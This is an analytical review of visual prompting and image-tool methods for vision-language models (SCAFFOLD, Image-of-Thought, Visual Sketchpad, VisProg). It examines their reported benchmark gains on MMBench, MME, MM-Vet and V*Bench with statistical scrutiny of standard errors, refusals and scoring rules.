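Across 11 tests, GPT-4V's average score was 45.7 with a plain prompt, 48.8 with "Let's think step by step", and 55.3 with SCAFFOLD. The largest gain, from 51.7% to 75.0% on questions about position, amounts to 14 more correct answers in a sample of 60. SCAFFOLD's dots don't seem to need exact positions, since the benefit remained when Lei and colleagues moved each one at random by about a quarter of the spacing. In crowded scenes, though, GPT-4V sometimes linked an object to the wrong dot.

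The V\*Bench results show the limits of a grid. On questions about the attributes of small objects, Lei and colleagues recorded how often GPT-4V answered correctly and how often it gave no valid answer, typically because it reported that it couldn't find the object. Subtracting both percentages from 100 gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Method | Correct | No valid answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
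| Plain prompt | 21.7% | 72.2% | 6.1% |
| SCAFFOLD | 31.3% | 26.2% | 42.5% |
| SCAFFOLD, then a crop around the coordinates | 45.2% | 14.8% | 40.0% |

With the grid, GPT-4V attempted many more questions but got most of the additional ones wrong. The grid helped it give an object's coordinates without making the object easier to see. Cropping the image around those coordinates raised the share of correct answers by another 14 percentage points.

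### When an operation can help at all

All these operations compute a new picture from existing pixels, and information theory limits what that can achieve. Let X be the image the model has received, Y = f(X) the result of a fixed operation on it, and A the correct answer. The data-processing inequality states that

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A boxed, greyed or enlarged copy of an image can't reveal more about the answer than the image itself does. A perfect reader of X would therefore gain nothing from Y.

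A VLM can still gain from an operation in three ways. The tool may work from a sharper copy of the image than the model received, so Y is no longer computed from X and the inequality doesn't apply. The tool may be a specialist model with a skill the VLM lacks. Or it may present the same content in a form that the VLM reads more accurately.

### Recovering detail lost in downscaling

Suppose a photograph 3,840 pixels wide contains a sign 60 pixels wide, and the model receives the photograph at a width of 1,280. The sign shrinks to 20 pixels, which is less than one 28-pixel patch. Now suppose a tool crops a strip 640 pixels wide from the original and enlarges it to 1,280. The sign becomes 120 pixels wide, or about four patches. In general, the width of an object in patches is

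(object width ÷ width of the picture or crop) × (width the model receives ÷ patch size)

For the whole photograph this is 60/3,840 × 1,280/28 ≈ 0.7, and for the crop it is 60/640 × 1,280/28 ≈ 4.3.

The formula gives the same result when the tool crops the shrunken copy by mistake. The strip is then only 213 pixels wide, but enlarging it to 1,280 pixels still makes the sign 120 pixels wide.

| Picture the model receives | Width of the sign | Patches across | Original pixels it is based on |
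|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph, shrunk | 20 px | 0.7 | 20 |
| Crop of the shrunken copy, enlarged | 120 px | 4.3 | 20 |
| Crop of the original, enlarged | 120 px | 4.3 | 60 |

Only the last row contains new detail. A developer gets this detail only by running the tools on the full-size photograph instead of a shrunken copy. Drawing boxes or rulers, or converting to greyscale, leaves the sign at 0.7 patches with either file, as long as the tool returns the whole picture at the same size.

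The problem is smaller on newer models but hasn't gone away. A model that accepts images 2,576 pixels wide, as recent Claude models do, would receive the sign at about 40 pixels, or 1.4 patches. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured the effect by having models read random five-character codes on plain backgrounds of different sizes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read capital letters 4.2 pixels tall half of the time on an image 1,024 pixels wide, but on an image 8,000 pixels wide the letters had to be 12.0 pixels tall for the same accuracy. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the required height rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels.

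They also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Sending an overview plus up to nine tiles cut from the original raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, but largely because OpenAI's service rejects very large images at its default setting, and rejected images counted as wrong answers.

### Making the same pixels easier to read

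The middle row of the sign table often helps, even though the inequality implies it should be worthless. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three open VLMs with seven or eight billion parameters. They collected questions that a model got wrong with the whole image but right when it also received a crop from the original. They then replaced that crop with simpler alternatives to see which were enough. As a control, they applied each alternative to a random region of the same size.

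On two tests with fine detail, and with the first image shrunk to half its pixels or fewer, the alternatives rescued these shares of the questions:

| What the model received | Right region | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| Image with everything else masked | 23–38% | 9–15% |
| Crop of the shrunken image, not enlarged | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Crop of the shrunken image, enlarged | 65–74% | 1–2% |

Enlarging pixels that the model had already received thus fixed about two-thirds or more of the failures. Removing the background, as segmentation can, fixed far fewer. This is plausibly because the encoder turns each patch into a single vector, so a sign that fills only part of one patch shares its vector with the wall behind it. When the sign is enlarged to cover several patches, it gets vectors of its own. This fits earlier findings that models recognise a small object better when it spans more image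 tokens (*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2024) and that they attend to the right place even when they answer wrongly (*MLLMs Know Where to Look*, 2025).

New detail matters more when the image has been shrunk further. Ge and colleagues found that 23–50% of the rescued questions needed pixels from the original when the model had received one-seventeenth of the original's pixels, and 12–23% when it had received a quarter. The sign example, at one-ninth, falls between these two reductions. Enlarging pixels the model has already seen helps only up to a point. For objects, the benefit kept growing up to 6 to 12 times their initial size per side. For text, it levelled off by 4 times and larger versions did worse, so the sixfold enlargement of the sign may be more than it needs.

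These figures are a best case for Image-of-Thought because Ge and colleagues used regions that people had marked by hand, so the crops always showed the right object. Still, adding the crop changed between 3 and 53 right answers to wrong ones in each combination of model, test and image size.

### Borrowing a specialist's skill

A detector's output is also computed from the pixels, so it contains no new information about the scene, but it reflects what the detector learned in training, which the VLM may not have learned. The value of that knowledge depends on how much better the detector is than the VLM and how often it is right.

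A simple calculation makes the condition precise. Let p be the chance that the returned image shows the right thing, g the gain in accuracy when it does, and l the loss when it doesn't. The operation helps on average if p·g > (1 − p)·l, which is the same as

p > l / (g + l)

In tests by Yan and colleagues, a picture that did not follow the request at all lowered scores on three-dimensional scenes by 9.3 points. If a correct picture raised scores by the same amount, the tool would have to be right more than half the time to help overall. The smaller Grounding DINO scored 50.4% on descriptions it had no training for, so it would barely meet that threshold. A correct result is much more likely with plain nouns and common objects.

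Specialist models' lead over VLMs has also shrunk since 2023, when GPT-4V could place only a quarter of its boxes correctly. Vohra and Xu tested a two-step zoom that uses no detector. The VLM gives the edges of the region it needs as fractions of the image's width and height, then receives a crop of that region from the original image, along with an overview. This matched or beat tiling the image on the Gemini models and came within 2.5 points of tiling on the Claude models, using about 40% as many image tokens.

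To choose a region, the model still has to know that something is missing. When a detail had disappeared, Claude and Gemini each replied about half of the time that they couldn't tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43–48% of these cases, and Claude in 5–9%. For Claude, sending tiles only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 points of always sending them, and used 62–70% as many image tokens. Image-of-Thought's planning prompt forbids the model to answer at that stage, so a developer who wanted to use unsure replies this way would have to ask the question once before planning any operations.

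## What Image-of-Thought did to accuracy on visual question answering

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without Image-of-Thought on MMBench and MME. They tested only GPT-4o on MM-Vet. Both models date from 2024 and newer generations have replaced them, so the scores are historical.

| Test | Maximum | Model | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (dev) | 100 | GPT-4o | 86.2 | 87.6 | +1.4 |
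| MMBench (dev) | 100 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.0 | 79.6 | +8.6 |
| MME | 2,800 | GPT-4o | 2254.1 | 2396.1 | +142.0 |
| MME | 2,800 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1571.4 | 1686.1 | +114.7 |
| MM-Vet | 100 | GPT-4o | 70.5 | 72.2 | +1.7 |

Every total score rose with Image-of-Thought, but the gains are less reliable than they appear. Most of GPT-4o's gain on MME comes from two of the 14 subtasks, and the gain on one of those probably reflects fewer refusals. Its gains on the other two tests are small enough that they could be due to chance. Gemini gained more on MMBench, but its baseline score looks too low, which would exaggerate the gain.

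### How the three tests score answers

MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions about 20 abilities, from judging the mood of a picture to reading diagrams. The English development ("dev") set has 1,164 questions, according to the MMBench repository of OpenCompass, which develops the test. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scoring rule called CircularEval. The tester asks each question once per answer option, shifting the options by one place each time, and the model has to answer correctly every time. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time on one attempt, but only (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the time under this rule. GPT-4V scored 74.3% on the dev set under CircularEval, 10.8 points lower than with one attempt per question.

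Zhou and colleagues describe their score as the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. They report more than four thousand data points in the dev set, which suggests they counted each reordered copy of a question separately. If they also scored the copies separately, their percentages would be higher than under CircularEval.

MME uses yes/no questions. Each image has two, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, score each subtask by adding two percentages:

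score = accuracy + accuracy⁺

Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model gets right, and accuracy⁺ is the percentage of images for which it gets both questions right. The score is the sum of the two, so the maximum is 200. Random guessing scores about 50 + 25 = 75, and answering "yes" every time scores 50 + 0 = 50. A reply that doesn't begin with "yes" or "no" counts as wrong.

Ten MME subtasks test perception and four test what Fu and colleagues call cognition, such as arithmetic and translation. The subtasks have between 20 and 200 images each but count equally in the total, so one image in the position subtask (30 images) counts as much as nearly seven in the landmark subtask (200 images). The image counts add up to 1,187, or 2,374 questions, but *Learning from Another Angle*, a 2026 paper, lists 2,373.

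*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 218 open-ended questions about 200 images. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The overall score is the average grade times 100. The benchmark also has separate scores for six skills, but most questions need more than one skill, so the same few questions can affect several scores.

### How large a gain could chance produce?

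A test is a sample of the questions one could ask, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a model that answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For GPT-4o on MMBench, the standard error is √(0.862 × 0.138/1,164), or about 1.0 point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same formula to a model with 50% accuracy on a 164-question test and gets 4 points. If two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A gain smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell from chance.

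For MM-Vet, the formula gives an upper limit, because its partial credit varies less than all-or-nothing marks. On MME, each image contributes 0, 50 or 200 to its subtask's average, so the squared standard error of a subtask with average m over n images is at most m(200 − m)/n. The squared standard error of the total score is the sum of those of the 14 subtasks.

| Result | Distinct items | Gain | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ error |
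|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, GPT-4o | 1,164 questions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| MMBench, Gemini | 1,164 questions | 8.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| MME, GPT-4o | 1,187 images | 142.0 | at most 48 | at least 3.0 |
| MME, Gemini | 1,187 images | 114.7 | at most 77 | at least 1.5 |
| MM-Vet, GPT-4o | 218 questions | 1.7 | at most 4.3 | at least 0.4 |

Counting the reordered copies on MMBench as four thousand separate questions would roughly halve the standard errors, but it would understate them because a model that fails one copy is likely to fail the others. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, notes that standard errors that account for repeated questions can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

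The error estimates in the table are probably too large in one respect, because each model answered the same questions with and without the method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question in such cases. If the method corrects b wrong answers and makes c right answers wrong, out of n questions, the gain is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

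Zhou and colleagues do not report b and c, but their category scores imply a minimum for b + c. GPT-4o's net gain on MMBench is about 16 questions, which exceeds two standard errors only if about 66 or fewer answers changed between right and wrong. If the 20 categories have about 58 questions each, the categories that improved gained about 36 correct answers and those that got worse lost about 19. That makes about 55 changes, not counting any that cancelled out within a category. About a dozen more would make the gain indistinguishable from chance. Gemini's gain is about 100 questions, far too many for chance to explain.

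### MME: position and celebrities

| Subtask (images) | GPT-4o without | Change | Gemini without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (30) | 118.3 | +60.0 | 103.3 | −13.3 |
| Celebrity (170) | 0.0 | +50.1 | 157.6 | +2.6 |
| Numerical calculation (20) | 155.0 | +21.8 | 107.5 | +70.0 |
| Code reasoning (20) | 177.5 | +10.5 | 150.0 | +28.7 |
| Commonsense reasoning (70) | 178.5 | +7.9 | 123.6 | −54.3 |
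| Artwork (200) | 141.1 | +5.8 | 137.0 | −11.2 |
| Colour (30) | 185.0 | +3.3 | 155.0 | −13.3 |
| Posters (147) | 189.5 | +1.0 | 90.5 | −9.9 |
| Scene (200) | 147.2 | +0.8 | 67.5 | +18.3 |
| Text translation (20) | 200.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | +65.0 |
| Count (30) | 180.0 | −0.7 | 150.3 | +14.8 |
| Reading text (20) | 192.5 | −0.8 | 135.0 | +25.0 |
| Existence (30) | 200.0 | −8.8 | 78.3 | +8.4 |
| Landmark (200) | 189.3 | −9.3 | 41.0 | −16.2 |

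Position and celebrity questions account for about 110 of GPT-4o's 142 extra points. The position questions ask where objects are in the picture or relative to each other. There are 30 images with two questions each, so the position score of 178.3 means GPT-4o got both questions right on 26 images and one right on three others, for 55 correct answers out of 60. The earlier score of 118.3 fits anywhere from 37 to 43 correct answers, so the 60-point gain represents 12 to 18 more correct answers.

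This is the most convincing improvement in the study, despite the small sample. GPT-4o also gained 9.7 points on spatial relationships and 9.5 on object localization in MMBench, and 5.9 on spatial awareness in MM-Vet. These gains agree with tests by Hu and colleagues, in which marked images helped two GPT-4 models on spatial questions. Gemini gained 3.9 and 8.5 points on the two MMBench categories but lost 13.3 on MME position.

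GPT-4o got none of the 340 celebrity questions right, however, which poor face recognition alone cannot explain. Each question shows a person's face in a red box and asks whether the person is a named actor, so blind guessing would get about half right. Refusals would easily explain the zero, because MME counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's models refused such questions. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-4V scored zero on this subtask because it refused to answer questions about individuals, and *A Challenger to GPT-4V?* (2023) reports the same. In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), GPT-4o failed to name celebrities under three kinds of prompt, although it could describe what they looked like. In *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" to yes/no questions about whether a particular person was in an image. The paper also quotes GPT-4o attributing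 the reply to safety rules, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

The new score of 50.1 is below the 75 expected from guessing and about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. It also fits a model that answers both questions correctly for a quarter of the images and refuses the rest. Either way, GPT-4o became more willing to answer, but the score is not evidence that the extra pictures helped it recognise anyone. The Image-of-Thought prompts tell the model to choose one of the options as its final answer, which may have discouraged refusals. Gemini, which already scored 157.6, gained only 2.6 points.

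Excluding the position and celebrity subtasks, GPT-4o gains about 32 points over the other 12, from 89.0% to 90.3% of the maximum. That is less than one standard error, which is at most 42 points for these subtasks.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise gains on the cognition subtasks, which they report as 5.6% for GPT-4o and 23.9% for Gemini. They suggest that the method helps by making the model spell out how it arrives at an answer. These are gains of 40 and 109 points out of 800 on MME. More than half of GPT-4o's gain comes from numerical calculation, which has 20 images. Gemini gained 164 points on three subtasks with 20 images each and lost 54 on commonsense reasoning, which has 70. Its total on the ten perception subtasks rose by only 5 points out of 2,000.

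Some scores are also odd. A subtask with 20 images can only produce multiples of 2.5, yet GPT-4o with Image-of-Thought scores 176.8 on numerical calculation, 188.0 on code reasoning and 191.7 on reading text. Perhaps some questions got no usable reply and were left out of the average, in which case the scores with and without the method don't cover exactly the same questions.

### MMBench: half the categories up, half down

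| Category | GPT-4o without | Change | Gemini without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 54.7 | +15.3 | 56.7 | −18.7 |
| Physical relation | 51.0 | +10.7 | 45.7 | −4.2 |
| Celebrity recognition | 83.8 | +10.7 | 76.5 | +12.6 |
| Spatial relationship | 77.9 | +9.7 | 63.3 | +3.9 |
| Object localization | 66.7 | +9.5 | 56.5 | +8.5 |
| Attribute comparison | 71.6 | +2.9 | 76.0 | +2.0 |
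| Physical property reasoning | 75.3 | +2.3 | 58.0 | +0.4 |
| Image topic | 92.1 | +0.8 | 71.4 | +12.8 |
| Attribute recognition | 93.9 | +0.1 | 80.7 | +8.7 |
| Future prediction | 73.8 | 0.0 | 51.5 | +4.6 |
| Action recognition | 96.7 | 0.0 | 72.1 | +21.8 |
| Nature relation | 98.3 | −0.5 | 86.6 | +4.5 |
| Structured image-text understanding | 90.7 | −1.0 | 60.6 | +17.0 |
| Image scene | 99.0 | −1.0 | 80.3 | +10.8 |
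| Reading text | 98.7 | −2.5 | 84.6 | +2.6 |
| Identity reasoning | 99.4 | −2.8 | 83.0 | +11.3 |
| Function reasoning | 92.7 | −4.2 | 78.9 | +7.3 |
| Social relation | 92.4 | −6.4 | 75.0 | +14.5 |
| Image style | 94.3 | −6.6 | 70.8 | +9.9 |
| Image emotion | 84.0 | −7.0 | 66.5 | +16.5 |

GPT-4o improved in nine categories, got worse in nine and stayed level in two. Most improvements were on questions about position or comparing objects, where a box or guide line could plausibly help. Several larger losses were on questions about the picture as a whole, such as its style or mood, where a box around one object adds little. But a category has only about 58 questions, so a change of seven percentage points is about four questions.

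Refusals may also explain some of GPT-4o's gain on celebrity recognition. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 74% of the questions GPT-4V refused came from the celebrity recognition category, which also covers landmarks and well-known objects. They estimated that GPT-4V's test-set score would rise from 74.3% to at most 76.2% if it answered every refused question correctly. That possible 1.9-point gain is larger than the 1.4 points GPT-4o gained from Image-of-Thought on the dev set.

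Gemini improved in 18 of the 20 categories, all except physical relation and image quality. Its score on image quality, which covers properties such as blur, brightness and contrast, fell from 56.7 to 38.0, while GPT-4o's rose from 54.7 to 70.0.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that sending several images reduced their resolution. This could explain Gemini's drop on image quality, since sharpness is hard to judge from a shrunken copy. It explains GPT-4o's losses less well, because judging mood or style needs little resolution, and the model's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on reading text, which needs a lot.

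Most of the gains in the text of the paper are relative:

| Result | Printed gain | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, physical relation | 20.98% | 51.0 | 61.7 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o, object localization | 16.34% | 66.7 | 76.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o, spatial relationship | 12.45% | 77.9 | 87.6 | 9.7 |
| Gemini, action recognition | 30.24% | 72.1 | 93.9 | 21.8 |
| Gemini, image emotion | 24.81% | 66.5 | 83.0 | 16.5 |
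| Gemini, image topic | 17.92% | 71.4 | 84.2 | 12.8 |

The figure for object localization appears to be a mistake, because the category scores in the paper's appendix give a relative gain of 14.2%.

### Gemini's low starting point

Gemini's gain on MMBench is too large to be chance, but the pictures may not have caused it. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for VLMs, lists MMBench leaderboard scores of 84.8% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues' baseline for GPT-4o is close to its leaderboard score, at 86.2%, but their baseline for Gemini is about 13 points below its leaderboard score, at 71.0%. Even with Image-of-Thought, Gemini reached only 79.6%. The leaderboard may use different questions or a different scoring rule, but that should affect both models.

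One possible explanation is that they tested an older model. Their footnote gives the model's name as "gemini-pro-vision-1.5", which combines the names of two generations. Liu and colleagues measured 70.9% for the earlier one, Gemini Pro Vision, on the same dev set under CircularEval, though the match could be a coincidence.

Image-of-Thought may also have raised Gemini's score by getting it to answer in the required format more often than the baseline prompt did, even if it understood the images no better. Liu and colleagues found that none of the commercial models they tested reliably answered in the multiple-choice format, so they had GPT-4 work out which option a reply meant. Zhou and colleagues required an exact match.

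The MME scores suggest a similar problem. Without Image-of-Thought, Gemini scored 78.3 on whether an object is present and 75.0 on translation, about what guessing would earn. On landmarks it scored 41.0, less than a model that always answers "yes". Its total of 1571.4 was lower than the 1615.6 that the paper lists for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The most likely reason for these low scores is that many replies contained no usable "yes" or "no". Image-of-Thought raised some of the scores and lowered others, including landmarks, which fell to 24.8.

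### What the pictures added on MM-Vet

Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MM-Vet with neither written reasons nor pictures, with the written reasons only, and with both, which separates the effect of the reasons from that of the pictures.

| Skill | GPT-4o alone | With written reasons | With reasons and pictures | Added by the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 57.0 | 56.2 | 60.0 | +3.8 |
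| Spatial awareness | 72.0 | 74.3 | 77.9 | +3.6 |
| Recognition | 64.7 | 65.0 | 65.6 | +0.6 |
| Language generation | 61.5 | 60.9 | 61.4 | +0.5 |
| Reading text | 80.1 | 82.9 | 83.3 | +0.4 |
| Maths | 85.4 | 92.3 | 91.9 | −0.4 |
| Total | 70.5 | 70.9 | 72.2 | +1.3 |

The reasons alone added 0.4 points and the pictures another 1.3, equivalent to about three more fully correct answers on 218 questions. The 0.4 points could be grading noise, since in Yu and colleagues' results the total for a single set of answers varied by 0.1 to 0.6 between GPT-4's five gradings.

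Spatial awareness again shows the most convincing pattern, rising 2.3 points with the reasons and a further 3.6 with the pictures. On reading text, nearly all of the gain came from the reasons. The paper reports that removing the pictures changed scores by −6.76% for knowledge and −4.85% for spatial awareness in relative terms, which are drops of 3.8 and 3.6 points.

In maths, the model did slightly better with the reasons alone, scoring 92.3 against 91.9. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pictures introduced extra symbols that misled the model, but the gap is too small to need an explanation. Several maths scores in Yu and colleagues' results, such as 3.8, 7.7 and 11.5, match one, two and three correct answers out of 26. With 26 questions, the gap is a tenth of the credit for one question, and the 6.5-point gain over GPT-4o alone equals fewer than two questions.

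The comparison with written reasons also does not test chain of thought, because the reasons only justify the choice of each operation. A low score for them does not show how much GPT-4o would have gained from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### The missing comparisons

The most important missing baseline is plain chain of thought on MMBench and MME. Image-of-Thought calls the model a second time and prompts it to think before answering, and either could help even without the added images. In Lei and colleagues' tests of SCAFFOLD, "Let's think step by step" alone gave GPT-4V about a third of the gain it got from the full method. A fair baseline would also use the same instruction to choose one of the options, so that refusals and badly formatted replies count equally against both methods.

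Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether the gain in accuracy depends on what the pictures show. They could have replaced each crop with a random region of the same size, as Ge and colleagues later did with open models, or sent extra copies of the original image. If accuracy rose just as much, the content of the pictures could not be the cause. Experiments with newer models have since included such controls.

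They also report a single score for each model and condition. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, which reduces variation between runs but doesn't remove it. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4's grades varied even at that setting. Several runs per condition would show how much of a gain of 1.4 or 1.7 points remains when the test is repeated. Publishing how many answers the method corrected and how many it made wrong would let readers calculate the question-by-question standard error.

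## Letting the model see each result before the next step

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the model chose every image operation before it saw any result. A model that sees each returned image before choosing the next operation can discard a bad crop, try another tool or stop early. Visual Sketchpad, which Hu and colleagues published in the same year as Image-of-Thought, works this way and also requires no training.

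### One turn of the loop

A turn has three parts. In the thought, p, the model writes what it wants to find out next. In the action, a, it writes Python code that crops, marks or analyses an image. The observation, o, is whatever the code returns, usually a picture but sometimes text such as the coordinates of a box. The context, c, is everything the model has received and written so far. After turn t it becomes

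c(t+1) = (c(t), p(t), a(t), o(t+1))

The starting context, c(0), contains the prompt, the question and the original image. Everything stays in the context, so a model choosing its third action still has the first two pictures and its own remarks about them. The turns repeat until the model gives an answer and writes TERMINATE.

The prompt lists the available functions with their inputs and a short description, but not their code. One function runs Grounding DINO and draws numbered boxes. Others print numbered marks on segmented regions, crop the image, or lay one picture over another. A depth function runs the Depth Anything model and shows nearer surfaces in warmer colours. Because the model writes code, it can pass the result of one operation to the next, for example by cropping to a box that the detector has just returned. Image-of-Thought does not allow operations to be chained in this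 way.

Hu and colleagues also put warnings in the function descriptions. They tell the model that the detector may miss objects or find the wrong ones, and that it should double-check the detector's output. They also tell it not to use the segmentation function to look for small objects. Six worked examples follow the descriptions.

In their published log, GPT-4o recovers from a failed detection while working out whether a red balloon in a photograph is above or below a white one. It first runs the detector on the whole image. The returned picture has no boxes on the balloons, so GPT-4o writes that the detector has missed them and calls a function that searches the image in smaller windows. Two of the enlarged patches it gets back show both balloons, and GPT-4o answers correctly that the red one is below. A fixed plan to detect the balloons and then zoom in on them would have failed, because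 the first detection didn't locate them.

### Searching a photograph in windows

Each search window is a third of the image's width and height, and the window moves by two-ninths of the image at a time. A row therefore has

(1 − 1/3) ÷ (2/9) + 1 = 4 windows

and the whole image has 4 × 4 = 16. Neighbouring windows overlap by 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 of the image, so any object no wider or taller than that appears whole in at least one window. An object also takes up three times as much of a window's width as it does of the image's width, which makes it easier to detect.

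V\*Bench tests this ability to find small things. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V\**, built it from 191 photographs that average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. For 115 photographs, the question asks about an attribute of one object, such as its colour or material, and has four options. For the other 76, it asks about the relative position of two objects and has two options. Wu and Xie wrote the questions so that a model could not easily guess the answer without locating the objects. People answered 98.95% correctly and GPT-4V answered 55.0% correctly, while random guessing would score 36.0%.

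Wu and Xie considered it too inefficient to search every part of a very large image, so they trained models to search selectively. One model lists the objects it needs but can't make out. A second model looks for each one. If it doesn't find the object, it divides the image into smaller parts and starts with the part where the object is most likely to be. It reached the target in 4.65 steps on average, compared with 6.62 for the best search without such guidance.

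Their tests also show that guided search works better than running a detector once on the whole photograph. A version of their model scored 45.0% on V\*Bench with no search, 62.3% with boxes from the detector Grounding DINO, and 75.4% with guided search.

### What the loop did to accuracy

Hu and colleagues tested two GPT-4 models on seven visual tests and seven mathematical tasks. In most of the mathematical tasks, the input is text, such as a table of connections in a network, and the model draws a picture of it. In the geometry task, the model receives a diagram and the code that drew it, and can add lines to the diagram.

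| Test | GPT-4o alone | Change with Sketchpad | GPT-4 Turbo alone | Change with Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 66.0 | +14.3 | 52.5 | +18.5 |
| Relative depth | 71.8 | +12.1 | 66.1 | +2.4 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 48.6 | +9.7 | 30.9 | +11.5 |
| Spatial relations | 72.0 | +9.1 | 68.5 | +11.9 |
| Matching points between images | 73.3 | +7.5 | 48.8 | +3.5 |
| Jigsaw | 64.0 | +6.7 | 64.7 | +3.8 |
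| MMVP | 85.3 | +1.0 | 71.0 | +2.3 |
| Maximum flow in a network | 25.0 | +41.3 | 32.8 | +64.0 |
| Whether two networks match | 50.8 | +14.5 | 62.5 | +35.1 |
| Function parity | 84.4 | +10.3 | 80.5 | −9.0 |
| Function convexity | 87.2 | +7.7 | 57.0 | +20.3 |
| Geometry | 62.5 | +4.2 | 37.5 | +8.3 |
| Chess outcome | 61.1 | +3.5 | 50.4 | +13.8 |
| Whether two points connect | 96.1 | +2.3 | 66.0 | +31.6 |

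On V\*Bench, GPT-4o rose from 66.0% to 80.3% and GPT-4 Turbo from 52.5% to 71.0%. Hu and colleagues list 257 questions for this test, while Wu and Xie describe 191. No whole number of correct answers out of either total gives 80.3%, but all four scores fit a set of 238. With 238 questions, GPT-4o's gain is 34 correct answers, about three and a half times the standard error of the difference. The improvement is clearly real, but comparisons with V\*Bench scores from other papers are only approximate.

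Relative depth questions ask which of two marked points is nearer to the camera. GPT-4o answered 15 more of the 124 questions correctly and GPT-4 Turbo answered 3 more, although both could call the same depth function. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is better at interpreting the coloured depth map that the function returns.

The gain on MMVP is only three questions out of 300. MMVP's questions expose weaknesses in a common type of visual encoder, and GPT-4o already answered 85.3% of them correctly. The questions probably aren't hard because of the size of the objects, so a crop or a box helps less.

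The largest gains are on networks, where the model can draw the connections instead of tracing them through a table of zeros and ones. Some of this gain may come from calculation rather than the drawing, because the library that draws the network can also calculate a maximum flow. The scores don't show whether the model read an answer from the picture or computed it with code.

The clearest failure is on parity problems, which ask whether a function is even (f(−x) = f(x)), odd (f(−x) = −f(x)), or, like most functions, neither. On 383 such problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5% with Sketchpad, a drop of nearly three times the standard error of the difference. A plot can mislead. The function x³ + 0.1 is neither even nor odd, but it looks odd on a graph from −10 to 10 because the 0.1 is invisible next to values near 1,000. GPT-4o gained 10.3 points on the same problems, so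 the method doesn't always hurt accuracy. Hu and colleagues write that GPT-4 Turbo scored over 90% on both function tasks, but their table gives 77.3% for convexity and 71.5% for parity.

Poor planning caused few of the remaining errors. In a sample of ten problems from each visual test, people judged 92.8% of GPT-4o's plans valid. On the geometry problems, people drew the same extra line as GPT-4o 80% of the time.

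### Why errors spread in a fixed program

VisProg, the system in which a language model writes a whole program before anything runs, is the main point of comparison. Gupta and Kembhavi gave it 20 modules, including a detector, a cropping tool and a small question-answering model. For the question "Is there a vehicle at the top of the image?", a simplified program looks like this:

```
region = crop_top(image)
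boxes  = locate(region, "vehicle")
answer = "yes" if count(boxes) > 0 else "no"
```

If the detector misses the vehicle, the count is zero and the program answers "no" without checking that answer against the picture. In the balloon example, the same kind of miss led GPT-4o to search again.

If a program has four steps that each work 90% of the time, and one failure ruins the answer, the program succeeds 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. If the model notices half of the failures and retries each of those steps once, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the program succeeds 0.945⁴ ≈ 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how even an unreliable check on each step can help a long chain.

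For a fairer comparison, Hu and colleagues replaced VisProg's language model and question-answering module with GPT-4 models. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o alone | VisProg | Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 66.0 | 32.4 | 80.3 |
| MMVP | 85.3 | 17.3 | 86.3 |
| Relative depth | 71.8 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| Spatial relations | 72.0 | 37.8 | 81.1 |

VisProg made GPT-4o much worse on all four tests. It made GPT-4 Turbo worse on three and slightly better on relative depth, at 67.8% compared with 66.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to errors that pass from one module to the next.

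Error propagation probably doesn't fully explain the low score. The 32.4% on V\*Bench is below the 36% that Wu and Xie give for random guessing, and the original VisProg, with much weaker modules, scored 41.4% in their tests. Even a system that makes many errors should score near chance on multiple-choice questions if it always picks an option. The low score suggests that some programs crashed or returned something that didn't match any option. Wu and Xie had told the systems they tested to pick the most likely option when unsure.

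The comparison also changes several things at once. VisProg's planner never sees the image, and VisProg takes its answer from the program's last line and has no window search. A cleaner test would give GPT-4o the same tools as Sketchpad but make it plan every call in advance, as in Image-of-Thought. The closest available result is for Set-of-Mark with the original image included, which gives the model no further turns. It matched Sketchpad on the spatial questions but scored 12 points lower on V\*Bench, where the right operation depends on what earlier ones found.

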